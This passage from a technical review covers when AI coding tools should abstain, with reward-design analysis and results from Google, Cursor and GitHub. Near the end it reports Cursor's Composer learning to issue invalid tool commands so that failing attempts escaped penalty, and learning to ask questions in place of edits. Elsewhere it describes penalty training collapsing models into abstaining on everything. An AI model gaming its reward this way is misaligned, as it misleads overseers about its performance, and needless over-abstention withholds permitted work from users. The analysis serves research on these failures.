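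26.05 − 2 × 7.65 = +10.8

If the tool accepted everything, it would be 56.4 − 2 × 43.6 = −30.8.

This gain depends on the lenient definition of correct, which can include a program that fails a third of its tests and is therefore too broken to merge. Testing stops once a program has probably reached the 65% mark, so it can miss rare faults. In a fuller test of GPT-4o's programs, 57.7% passed at least 70% of the tests, but only 48.3% passed all of them. If the same proportion of the accepted programs had such faults, the net benefit would fall from +10.8 to about −2.

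The right limit also depends on λ. Jeong and colleagues report these error rates and coverages for DeepSeek-R1, from which the net benefit follows:

| Error limit | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Net benefit per 100, λ = 2 | Net benefit per 100, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 100% | +30 | −40 |
| 30% | 23.3% | 99.5% | +30 | −40 |
| 25% | 18.3% | 77.8% | +35 | −8 |
| 20% | 13.2% | 51.5% | +31 | +11 |
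| 15% | 4.3% | 7.6% | +7 | +6 |

At λ = 2 the choice makes little difference unless the limit is very strict, while at λ = 5 only the two strictest limits give a positive result.

A guarantee also needs enough calibration data. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, GPT-4o was wrong 18.5% of the time, well within a limit of 30%. But about 130 calibration problems were too few to prove that the error rate was under the limit, so the method accepted only 16.4% of the programs. Net benefit at λ = 2 fell from +44 to +13. A project with a hundred past merge conflicts would have the same problem.

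### When new code differs from the calibration data

The guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the calibration problems. If a team switches to another model or uses the tool on a project with different code, the threshold stays the same but the error rate above it can change. In the GPT-4o example, the gain at λ = 2 would disappear if the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose from 22.7% to a third. This change might not be visible in the scores.

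Zhou and colleagues tested a mild version of this by choosing thresholds on MBPP and applying them to HumanEval. Both datasets consist of short Python functions, which are far more alike than two software projects. The study reports no significant decline, but the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's refusals that were justified fell from 73% to 41%. That share hardly changed for CodeLlama and rose for WizardCoder. The numbers of refusals are small, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

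A tool could instead adjust its confidence threshold during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a way to do this using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. If a user dislikes an answer with a score of 0.7, every threshold below 0.7 would also have let it through, so one reaction gives information about many thresholds. The method limits the long-run error rate even if the questions change over time. Lee, Jung and Park tested it on question answering and dialogue. Feedback on code would be less reliable, because a developer may approve a merge whose fault appears weeks later.

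### Repository edits and merge conflicts

There is much less evidence for code that is part of a larger program. He et al. tested their score on BigCodeBench, which they call repository-scale, though its tasks mostly ask for single functions that use many libraries. Correct programs can give different outputs on these tasks, so they grouped programs by whether they met conditions in the specification. A wrong program had a higher uncertainty score than a correct one 67% of the time, down from 84% on LiveCodeBench.

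That drop removes most of the practical value. Suppose half of all programs are correct, and the scores of correct and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width. At λ = 2 and the best threshold, a score that ranks a correct program above a wrong one 84% of the time gives a net benefit of about +18 per 100 programs, while one that does so 67% of the time gives only about +3.

The test inputs are another weakness, because He and colleagues normally created them by altering the benchmark's own. When they generated inputs without using the benchmark's, the figure for LiveCodeBench fell from 84% to 79%. Inputs for a change deep inside a large program are harder to produce, since the code may depend on a database, a network or the time of day. Sampling also takes longer for patches, since each one needs an agent run and a build of the project, whereas ten short programs took about six seconds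 to write, run and compare.

Some scores for repository patches don't require running the code. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) scores patches against a list of criteria for each task and measures how well the scores rank successful patches above failed ones for the same SWE-bench task. This ranking helps a tool choose among several patches. But the measure provides little evidence about when to abstain, because it excludes tasks on which every patch failed, where the tool should submit nothing.

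None of these experiments includes merge conflicts. The models that Schesch and Ernst tested could abstain, but didn't give a confidence score that a team could compare with its own threshold. Researchers could easily use their data to test agreement by asking a model for several resolutions of each hunk. A hunk often can't run by itself, so the tool would have to compare the text of the resolutions or build the whole project for each one. Comparing text may work better for merges than for whole programs, since a correct resolution often just combines existing lines.

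Merges also have their own source of shared errors. Some conflicts, like several in the MergeBERT study, need information from elsewhere in the project. If the prompt leaves that information out, repeated samples from one model, and other models given the same prompt, could all agree on a wrong merge.

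## Training experiments on the reward for abstaining

A confidence score filters programs that a model has already written, while training with a reward for abstaining can change whether the model answers or abstains. Schesch and Ernst trained LLMergeJ, their model for Java merge conflicts, with such a reward, but they tried only one value. Researchers have compared several values on logic puzzles, mathematics, and factual and medical questions.

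### The reward for keeping a conflict

LLMergeJ earned one point for writing out its reasoning, one for correct formatting, and a third reward for the resolution itself:

| Output | Resolution reward |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the developers' text | 1.0 |
| Match after removing comments and normalising spacing | 0.5 |
| Conflict left unchanged | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The first two points are available whether the model merges or abstains, so only the resolution reward affects that choice. If the model has probability p of an exact match and otherwise gets nothing, the average reward for an attempt is p. Keeping the conflict therefore gives a higher average reward only when p is below 10%. By the formula for converting rewards, λ is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so under this reward the harm of a wrong merge counts one ninth as much as the benefit of a correct one.

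To match λ = 2, the reward for keeping the conflict would have to be 2/3. Leaving it at 0.1 and subtracting 1.7 for a wrong merge would have the same effect. A merge that differs from the developers' only in a comment earns 0.5, so if only the reward for keeping the conflict rose to 2/3, the model would do better to abstain than to write such a merge. The reward for that merge would have to rise too, preferably to 1.

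The right reward for keeping the conflict also depends on how many acceptable merges match the developers' text. If only 80% do, requiring a 67% chance of a match amounts to requiring an 83% chance that the merge is acceptable, which corresponds to λ = 5. For a true λ of 2, the reward should then be about 0.53.

### LLMergeJ before and after training

LLMergeJ started as R1 14B, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Schesch and Ernst trained it on 3,424 hunks from 67 Java repositories, none of them in the benchmark. For comparison, they trained Qwen3 14B by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model only to reproduce the developers' resolutions.

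| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unresolved | Net benefit, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 14B | 13.4% | 15.4% | 70.7% | −17.4 |
| LLMergeJ (R1 14B after GRPO) | 58.9% | 35.5% | 5.6% | −12.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16.6% | 8.7% | 74.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning | 44.7% | 36.1% | 19.2% | −27.5 |

Training gave LLMergeJ 45.5 more correct merges per 100 hunks and 20.1 more wrong ones, meaning merges that don't match the developers' code. It therefore raised net benefit for any λ below about 2.3. At λ = 2, the trained model is slightly better than the original but still worse than leaving every conflict unresolved.

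The low reward for abstaining may explain why LLMergeJ so rarely keeps a conflict, but this comparison can't establish that. Training also made the model much better at merging, and a better model should attempt more conflicts at any λ. Fine-tuning cut Qwen3's abstentions from 74.7% to 19.2% without any reward for abstaining, presumably because every training example contained a finished merge. To isolate the effect of the 0.1 reward, somebody would have to retrain the same model with a different value.

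The rows also differ in token limit. R1 14B could write up to 8,192 tokens per answer and LLMergeJ only 2,048, which if anything makes the gain from training look smaller. LLMergeJ made 14 more correct merges per 100 hunks than the fine-tuned Qwen3, with almost the same number of wrong ones. LLMergeJ and the fine-tuned Qwen3 started from different models, but Schesch and Ernst picked the best of 24 fine-tuned versions by their scores on the test itself, which favours fine-tuning.

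### How GRPO uses the reward

LLMergeJ's training used GRPO with groups of 16 outputs per conflict. GRPO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages the output, or discourages it if the advantage is negative.

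Suppose that 15 of the 16 outputs are wrong merges and one keeps the conflict, with the formatting and reasoning rewards equal. The average reward is 0.1/16 = 0.00625 and the standard deviation is 0.0242. The advantage of keeping the conflict is

(0.1 − 0.00625) / 0.0242 = 3.87

If the reward were 2/3 instead of 0.1, the average and the standard deviation would grow by the same factor, and the advantage would still be 3.87. Any positive reward for abstaining therefore has the same effect on conflicts that the model never solves.

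A single exact match in the group changes the result:

| Group of 16 outputs | Exact match | Conflict kept | Wrong merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kept, 15 wrong | – | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 1 exact, 1 kept, 14 wrong | +3.85 | +0.13 | −0.28 |
| 8 exact, 4 kept, 4 wrong | +1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 |
| 8 exact, 4 kept, 4 wrong, with a reward of 2/3 for keeping | +0.82 | 0 | −1.63 |

Keeping the conflict has a positive advantage only when its reward is higher than the average reward in its group. When that reward is 0.1, two exact matches among 15 attempts make the advantage negative. In the third row, training discourages keeping the conflict almost as strongly as it discourages a wrong merge, although the model gets a third of its attempts wrong. In the last row, keeping the conflict is neutral because two thirds of the attempts succeed, which is the break-even confidence for λ = 2.

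LLMergeJ's reward therefore encourages abstention on conflicts where the model almost never matches the developers' resolution, and discourages it on the rest. Schesch and Ernst see this as an advantage for conflicts with several valid resolutions. Most attempts at these miss the resolution the developers chose and score zero, so keeping the conflict scores above the group average. But such a conflict may be easy to resolve correctly even when the developers' exact choice is hard to match, and training the model to abstain then loses a useful merge.

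The reward also has no effect unless the model sometimes abstains. When all 16 outputs in a group are wrong merges, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. LLMergeJ's final average rate of keeping the conflict was 5.6%. If that rate applied equally to every conflict, about 40% of groups would contain no abstention.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a different problem, which affects models that nearly always abstain. The rewards are +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If only one response in a group of 16 attempts an answer, its advantage is +3.87 if it is correct and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. A penalty of 10 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the model learns to answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being correct.

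They also prove, for a simplified model, that training with a penalty can lead the model to abstain on everything. One condition is that answering everything would lose points on average. As this happens, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. In their tests, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters took fewer than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve. A team that retrained R1 14B with λ = 2 would face this risk, since the model gets only 47% of its attempted merges right and needs 67% to gain from answering.

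### Changing only the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the scores of the break-even rule (+1, 0 and −λ) as training rewards. They trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty keeps its larger effect.

The main experiment used copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, trained on 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The runs had the same data and starting model but different penalties (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20), so differences between their results are good evidence of the penalty's effect. Two small reservations are that the run without a penalty needed slightly different settings, and that the deduction for malformed or overlong answers also grew with the penalty.

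Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, the models got less than 2% wrong, and abstained on 5% to 15% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. Some of these abstentions may be due to the 4,096-token limit, which about 90% of the original model's answers to hard puzzles reached.

At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell to 10% by step 300. On hard puzzles it stayed above 95%. Stopping the run at step 80 would have given the false impression that the penalty makes the model abstain on easy and hard puzzles alike.

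The model trained at λ = 20 ended up abstaining on everything. This was a training failure rather than the best response to the penalty, because always abstaining scores zero, while the model trained at λ = 10 scored 0.56 under the same penalty of 20. The failure looks like the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, although nobody has checked whether their mechanism caused it.

The second experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows averages over 16 answers to each of 2,538 problems, with net benefit calculated from the rates.

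| Training penalty | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Net benefit, λ = 2 | Net benefit, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | +66 | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | +75 | +25 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | +74 | +25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | +71 | +30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | +57 | +35 |

A small penalty removed nearly half of the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by less than one per 100 problems. Larger penalties lost many more correct answers for each wrong one avoided. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lost 19 correct answers per 100 problems and avoided 2.5 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 7.6.

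Mohamadi and colleagues also scored every model under every penalty, using one answer per problem. The model trained with the matching penalty scored highest in three of five cases and narrowly lost to one trained with the next lower penalty in the other two. The training penalty therefore doesn't have to match the real λ exactly, but the model trained without a penalty did badly wherever the penalty for errors was high. They used results on these same problems to decide when to stop each training run, so the scores are probably a little high.

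The abstentions were mostly well placed. The model trained without a penalty answered almost everything and got 88.5% right overall, but only 33.6% right on the 154 problems where the λ = 1 model usually abstained. On the 878 problems where the λ = 10 model usually abstained, the model trained without a penalty got 75.2% right, which is still well short of the 91% needed to justify answering at λ = 10.

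A third experiment, on medical questions, is closer to merging in difficulty, since the model was right only half the time without a penalty. Trained at λ = 1, it attempted 54% of the questions and got 59% of those right. At λ = 5, it attempted 7% and got 87% of those right, for a net benefit of only 1.6 points per 100 questions. At λ = 10, it abstained on more than 99%. A strict penalty can make a weak model safe, but the model may then abstain on nearly every question.

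A developer can also undo the model's caution by asking again. On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 model each question until it answered, up to 64 times. Correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%. Retrying is therefore worthwhile if λ is below 3.75. A merge tool that automatically retries after each abstention would also produce more correct and more wrong answers, perhaps without its users realising it.

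### Penalties stated in the prompt

Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model for all penalties, because training a separate model for each is inconvenient. They picked a penalty at random for each MATH problem and stated it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

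The model trained with five different penalties, each stated in the prompt, performed slightly worse than a model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five. A model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same expected score under both kinds of training, because that score depends only on the average penalty. The model trained with five penalties seems to have learned the average first and made little use of the stated penalty after that.

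The same researchers tested 11 leading models without such training and found that they barely reacted to a stated penalty. None abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions. The partial exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% to 20.8%. In one arithmetic problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number.

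These 11 models date from 2024 and 2025. The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested, including GPT-5-mini, did adjust to stated scoring rules, so the weakness is no longer universal. For code, the latest evidence comes from *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026), which tested four small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Prompts that explicitly allowed abstention didn't reliably make them withhold incorrect programs.

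In the medical experiment, the prompts also stated the penalty during training, so the runs differed in wording as well as reward. But before penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 changed the model's abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9%. The large differences after training therefore came from the reward rather than the wording.

### Changing the reward for abstaining itself

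*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, to train models to answer questions using retrieved documents. One version scored both abstentions and wrong answers −1, and the other raised the score for abstaining to 0. With Llama 3.1 8B on the CRAG benchmark, the first version answered 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% wrongly. The second answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, which is better for any λ above about 0.18.

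They then varied the reward for abstaining, keeping the reward for a correct answer at +1 and for a wrong one at −1. LLMergeJ's reward of 0.1 would have to change in the same way. The last three columns show their results with different values of λ applied.

| Reward for abstaining | λ it implies | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Net benefit, λ = 1/3 | Net benefit, λ = 1 | Net benefit, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
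| −0.5 | 1/3 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | +49 | +31 | −23 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | +50 | +37 | −2 |
| +0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | +45 | +35 | +3 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward gives the best balance. But their main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, which assumes λ = 1, the value that a neutral reward implies. At λ = 3, only the model with the positive reward, of the three, does better than abstaining on everything.

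Their training records also agree with the group calculation for merges. The share of abstentions grew during training in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and shrank in groups with at least one correct answer.

Changing the reward for abstaining also changes the advantages of the other outputs, because all the advantages are calculated from the same average and standard deviation. In the earlier merge example, raising this reward from 0.1 to 2/3 lowered the advantage of an exact match from 1.00 to 0.82. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the reward for abstaining depend on how often the model's other answers to the same question were correct. Accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with a fixed reward of 0. They then calculated the advantages with the fixed reward and adjusted only those of the abstentions, which largely preserved accuracy. Each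 result comes from a single training run on 656 questions, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

The method leaves the break-even confidence at 50%, because the extra reward for abstaining is positive only when fewer than half of the attempts succeed. It trains the model more strongly toward that threshold, but a merge tool that needs 67% confidence would still require a change to the underlying reward.

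### Training the model to state its confidence

In the alternative approach of Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model always answers and also states a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is highest when it states q = p, and is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, it could earn the maximum by giving answers that it knew were wrong and stating zero confidence.

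*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed confidence rewards can reduce accuracy, mainly on harder questions.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Their reward cut calibration error to 0.03, from 0.37 with ordinary training, while accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. On six other datasets, the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large enough that a 67% confidence threshold could easily admit wrong answers. The model's ability to rank answers improved less than its calibration. On HotpotQA, it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, where chance is 50%.

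When λ changes, a team with such a model can adjust the threshold without retraining. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH by training their own confidence model and applying the break-even threshold for each λ. Direct training on abstention scored about the same at λ = 0, but 4.4 points per 100 problems higher at λ = 2 and 18.6 higher at λ = 10. The confidence model gave almost the same results with thresholds of 67% and 83%, so its confidence apparently seldom fell between them.

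Che and colleagues instead recommend training a model to report its confidence and applying the threshold only when the model is in use, because a model that must always answer during training can't learn to abstain on everything. The disagreement may come partly from the difficulty of the tasks. On MATH, a model that answered everything was right 88% of the time, which is enough to gain points at every penalty tested except 10. Merge models are far less accurate, so they are at greater risk of learning to always abstain, and training them to report confidence may be safer.

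### Rewards in code training

Most rewards for code discourage abstention or ignore it. *RefineRL* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail reward as standard in reinforcement learning on code, with a program scoring 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Like benchmark accuracy, this reward sets λ to zero.

*RLPF* (2026) goes further. A program that runs but gives the wrong output earns +0.10, one that crashes earns +0.05, one that doesn't compile earns 0, and an answer with no program in it earns −0.05. These graded rewards help a model that can't yet solve the task, since otherwise nearly all its attempts would earn the same reward, leaving it nothing to learn from. But they also give abstaining the lowest reward, even when the only alternative is a program that doesn't work.

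Rathnasuriya and Yang have proposed training code models with a separate output for abstaining, but they have no results yet. No published experiment seems to vary the reward for abstaining on code while keeping everything else the same.

Schesch and Ernst's training code and data are public, so another team could run that experiment on merges. The team could train the same model with rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 2/3 and 10/11 for keeping a conflict, which correspond to λ of about 0.11, 1, 2 and 10, and give full credit for matches after normalisation. Training LLMergeJ took four days on one GPU, so three runs at each setting would take 48 GPU-days. Dr. GRPO would be a better choice than GRPO because it omits the division by the standard deviation, which would weaken the differences between the rewards on the hardest conflicts.

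The team could start from LLMergeJ instead of R1 14B to reduce the risk of collapse, but this might not be enough, because LLMergeJ matches the developers on only 62% of its attempts and λ = 2 requires 67%. If half of its non-matching merges are acceptable, then 81% of its attempts are acceptable, and better labels might do as much to prevent a collapse as a better starting model.

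## Deployed systems that hold back edits

Some commercial coding tools also withhold edits that they predict will be wrong. The most detailed published results come from Google, where Cambronero and colleagues tested two filters for a bug-repair agent. One uses the bug report to skip bugs the agent is unlikely to fix, before the agent starts. The other checks each finished patch before a developer sees it.

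### Google's two filters

The report filter is a single call to a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its prompt contains the bug's title and description, the agent's tools and five signs of a fixable bug, such as a report that points to the exact file. The model must answer "success" or "failure", and the probability it gives to "success" is the score. The agent attempts a repair if the score is at least 50%, a threshold the researchers chose using a separate set of bugs.

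The patch filter first removes patches that break the build or the tests closest to the edited files. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the bug report and the original files to write a specification of what a correct fix should do. In a second call, it compares the patch with that specification and returns a yes-or-no verdict with a confidence score. A team can accept every patch that gets a yes, or only those with the highest scores.

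The main test was an offline replay of 174 bugs that people had reported at Google. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug, and an attempt succeeded if it passed a hidden test. On average, 11% of attempts succeeded. The report filter raised this rate to 21%, and both filters together raised it to as much as 53%.

Cambronero and colleagues call the higher figures filtered success, meaning the average success rate among bugs that have at least one patch left after filtering. Like precision, this measure excludes the withheld cases.

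Net benefit accounts for the lost fixes. The table assumes that developers see one patch per remaining bug and that λ is 0.5, meaning a wrong patch wastes half as much time as a correct one saves.

| Setting | Bugs left | Success rate | Correct | Wrong | Net benefit, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 174 | 11% | 19.6 | 154.4 | −57.5 |
| Report filter | 39 | 21% | 8.2 | 30.8 | −7.2 |
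| Both, every "yes" | 33 | 29% | 9.6 | 23.4 | −2.1 |
| Both, top quarter of scores | 25 | 35% | 8.8 | 16.3 | +0.6 |
| Both, top tenth of scores | 12 | 53% | 6.4 | 5.6 | +3.5 |

Only the two strictest settings are better than showing no patches. Compared with no filter, the strictest setting loses about 13 of 20 fixes and avoids about 149 wrong patches, which is worthwhile if λ is above 0.09. At λ = 2, even this setting would score about −5.

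These counts are approximate. A bug stays in the table if any of its 20 attempts produced an acceptable patch, so a tool that made only one attempt would have fewer bugs left. Choosing among 20 attempts is also why adding the patch filter can raise the number of fixes from 8.2 to 9.6. The first two rows count attempts that ended without a patch as wrong patches, so the results in those rows look somewhat worse than they were. With only 12 bugs, the 53% has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so the strictest setting could still have a negative net benefit.

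Both filters discard many good repairs. The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and the published rates imply that the report filter let through 17 of those 47. The patch filter accepted, on average per bug, 54% of the correct patches when it accepted every "yes" and 16% at its strictest setting.

The report filter's threshold of 50% would be right for λ = 1 if the scores were accurate probabilities. But only 21% of attempts on the bugs the filter accepted succeeded, so the scores are far too high. Cambronero and colleagues argue that the scores need only rank the bugs correctly. Correct ranking is enough to improve the success rate, but a team that wants to set the threshold from its own λ would have to recalibrate the scores first. The patch filter's stricter settings avoid the problem by accepting a fixed share of patches. This suits a team with fixed review time,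 but the filter will pass its top tenth even if every patch is bad.

In one case the patch filter got wrong, a bug report asked for a number to appear without decimals in one situation. The agent changed a constant, which removed the decimals everywhere. The specification also failed to limit the change to that situation, so the filter accepted the patch. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written both the patch and the specification from the same report, which is probably why they shared the error, as repeated samples from one model often do.

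### Google's bugs from live use

Cambronero and colleagues also studied 198 null pointer exceptions from a live deployment. These are crashes that occur when a program tries to use an object that isn't there. The agent made up to five attempts per bug, the patch filter removed some of the resulting patches, and a vote among the rest selected one. The engineers responsible for the code then decided whether to accept it.

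Of the patches that passed the build and tests, 38% were acceptable. The strictest patch filter raised that share to 62% and the break-even cost ratio from 0.6 to 1.6. The yes-or-no verdict alone made little difference.

The bugs and patches came from real use, but the comparison of filter settings was retrospective. Where no engineer had reviewed a patch, the researchers judged it themselves. They did not randomly turn the filter on for some developers and off for others, so the study doesn't measure how much time the filter saved. The 62% success rate also covers only the cases that passed the filter.

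The filter was less useful when a test could already reproduce the bug. On 50 such bugs, replayed offline, 50% of the patches that passed the test were acceptable, and the strictest filter raised this to 62%. If a developer was shown four patches that passed the test, there was a 74% chance that at least one was good, though the developer might have to read all four. For data races, in which threads interfere with one another, the filter did slightly worse than the test alone. The researchers suspect that it accepts patches that add a lock, even when the lock blocks other threads for longer than a Google engineer would allow.

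### Suggestions in a code editor

In a code editor, the decision to show or withhold an edit comes up at almost every keystroke. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company Cursor trained Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. By 2025, Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day.

Cursor illustrates the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. By the break-even rule, λ is 1/3, so the model should show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code, so the real threshold may differ.

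Cursor collected these rewards from its users. It released a version of the model, recorded which suggestions people accepted, and used the data for the next training step. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01.

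The benefit would then come from fewer rejections. For example, if users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, rejections would fall from 70 to 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made. If the accept rate instead rose by 28 percentage points, from 30% to 58%, accepted suggestions would increase by about half. Cursor didn't publish either model's accept rate.

GitHub reports similar changes for three 2025 releases of next edit suggestions, a feature of its Copilot assistant. The last column is based on the assumption that all the percentages are relative changes.

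| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Raising the threshold on an unchanged model would normally reduce the number of accepted suggestions. In the three releases that showed fewer suggestions, the number accepted stayed almost the same, so the models probably also got better at predicting edits or at judging when to show them. The reports don't show how much each change contributed, because the companies changed several things at once, whereas the training experiments varied only the penalty. GitHub tested nearly 30 other candidates before the November model passed its tests. Choosing a release by its test results tends to exaggerate the gain, and GitHub gives no sample sizes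 or margins of error.

Poor training data can also make a model cautious. GitHub trained its first model for this feature on finished pull requests. The model often suggested nothing, avoided unfinished code, and performed worse than a model without this training. GitHub then collected recordings of people editing code, and later added examples where the right choice was to make no edit.

### Copilot's separate filter

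Cursor trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions, whereas Copilot had a separate filter in 2022. According to Jackson and colleagues, a programmer who examined Copilot's software found a small statistical model with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the model's score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, the threshold implies a λ of about 0.18. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* mentions "contextual filtering", which is presumably the same mechanism.

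With a separate filter, a company can change the threshold without retraining the main model. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested such a filter in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, using records from 535 programmers at Microsoft who used Copilot. Their filter ranked an accepted suggestion above a rejected one 63% of the time when it had no information about the suggestion itself, and about 80% of the time when it did. Deciding before Copilot writes a suggestion saves computation but is much less accurate.

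At one setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and users had rejected 91.3% of those. For every 100 suggestions, it would hide about 48 that users rejected and 5 that they accepted, which is worthwhile if λ is above about 0.1. The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 38%. Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, but their formula subtracts too few of the hidden suggestions that users had accepted. They also note that only a study with users could show whether the filter makes programmers more productive.

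### Acceptance is a weak measure of correctness

A programmer may accept a suggestion without noticing a bug in it, as many students did in the repair experiment by Eladawy and colleagues. Programmers also reject good suggestions, sometimes because they are busy with something else. In an earlier study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues could predict acceptance with 62% accuracy from usage records alone, and with 84% accuracy when they also knew whether the programmer had been, for example, thinking or checking documentation.

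Because people delete some of the code they accept, GitHub's *The road to better completions* also counts the accepted characters that remain in the file. This is a better measure, but bugs that nobody notices also remain and count as successes.

Rewarding a model for accepted suggestions can also favour short fragments of code. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict whether programmers would accept a suggestion, then used it to score correct solutions to 164 Python problems, each cut off at every possible length. When the prompt included at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring version for more than 60 problems was no longer than the first fifth of the remaining code. For at least 40, it was a single token. Short fragments are less likely to contain mistakes, but they save the programmer less work.

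A code editor can also raise its acceptance rate by showing suggestions less often. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, which covers the company's own editor, describes the extreme case of a model that makes only obvious suggestions, about once an hour. Cognition instead kept the frequency of suggestions constant during development and tried to increase the amount of code that users accepted. In interviews, some users called a model too aggressive while others found the same model too timid, so Cognition added a setting that lets each user choose how aggressive the model is.

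Mozannar and colleagues' formula for the threshold suggests one reason for the disagreement. It divides the time spent waiting for and reading a suggestion by the time saved if the programmer accepts it. Suppose a suggestion takes 5 seconds to read and 10 seconds to adapt. The threshold is then 5/(30 − 10), or 25%, for someone who would need 30 seconds to write the code, and 50% for someone who would need 20 seconds.

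### When Cursor's agent stopped editing

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and makes larger edits than Tab. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trained it on users' reactions, producing a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Over time, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

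A score of zero for asking a question wouldn't normally cause this. When an edit is likely enough to succeed, it should earn more on average than a question, which limits how often the model asks. Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk in their reward kept the incentive from ever shifting toward editing.

They don't explain the quirk, but a simple example shows how it could happen. If a good edit scored 0 and a bad one −1, an edit with a 95% chance of success would score −0.05 on average, while asking a question instead would score 0. The model would therefore score highest by never editing, as the break-even rule predicts whenever a correct edit scores no higher than abstaining.

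An earlier fault in the training had a similar effect. Cursor had discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting these attempts as failures. An evaluation that leaves out crashed runs could reward the same behaviour.

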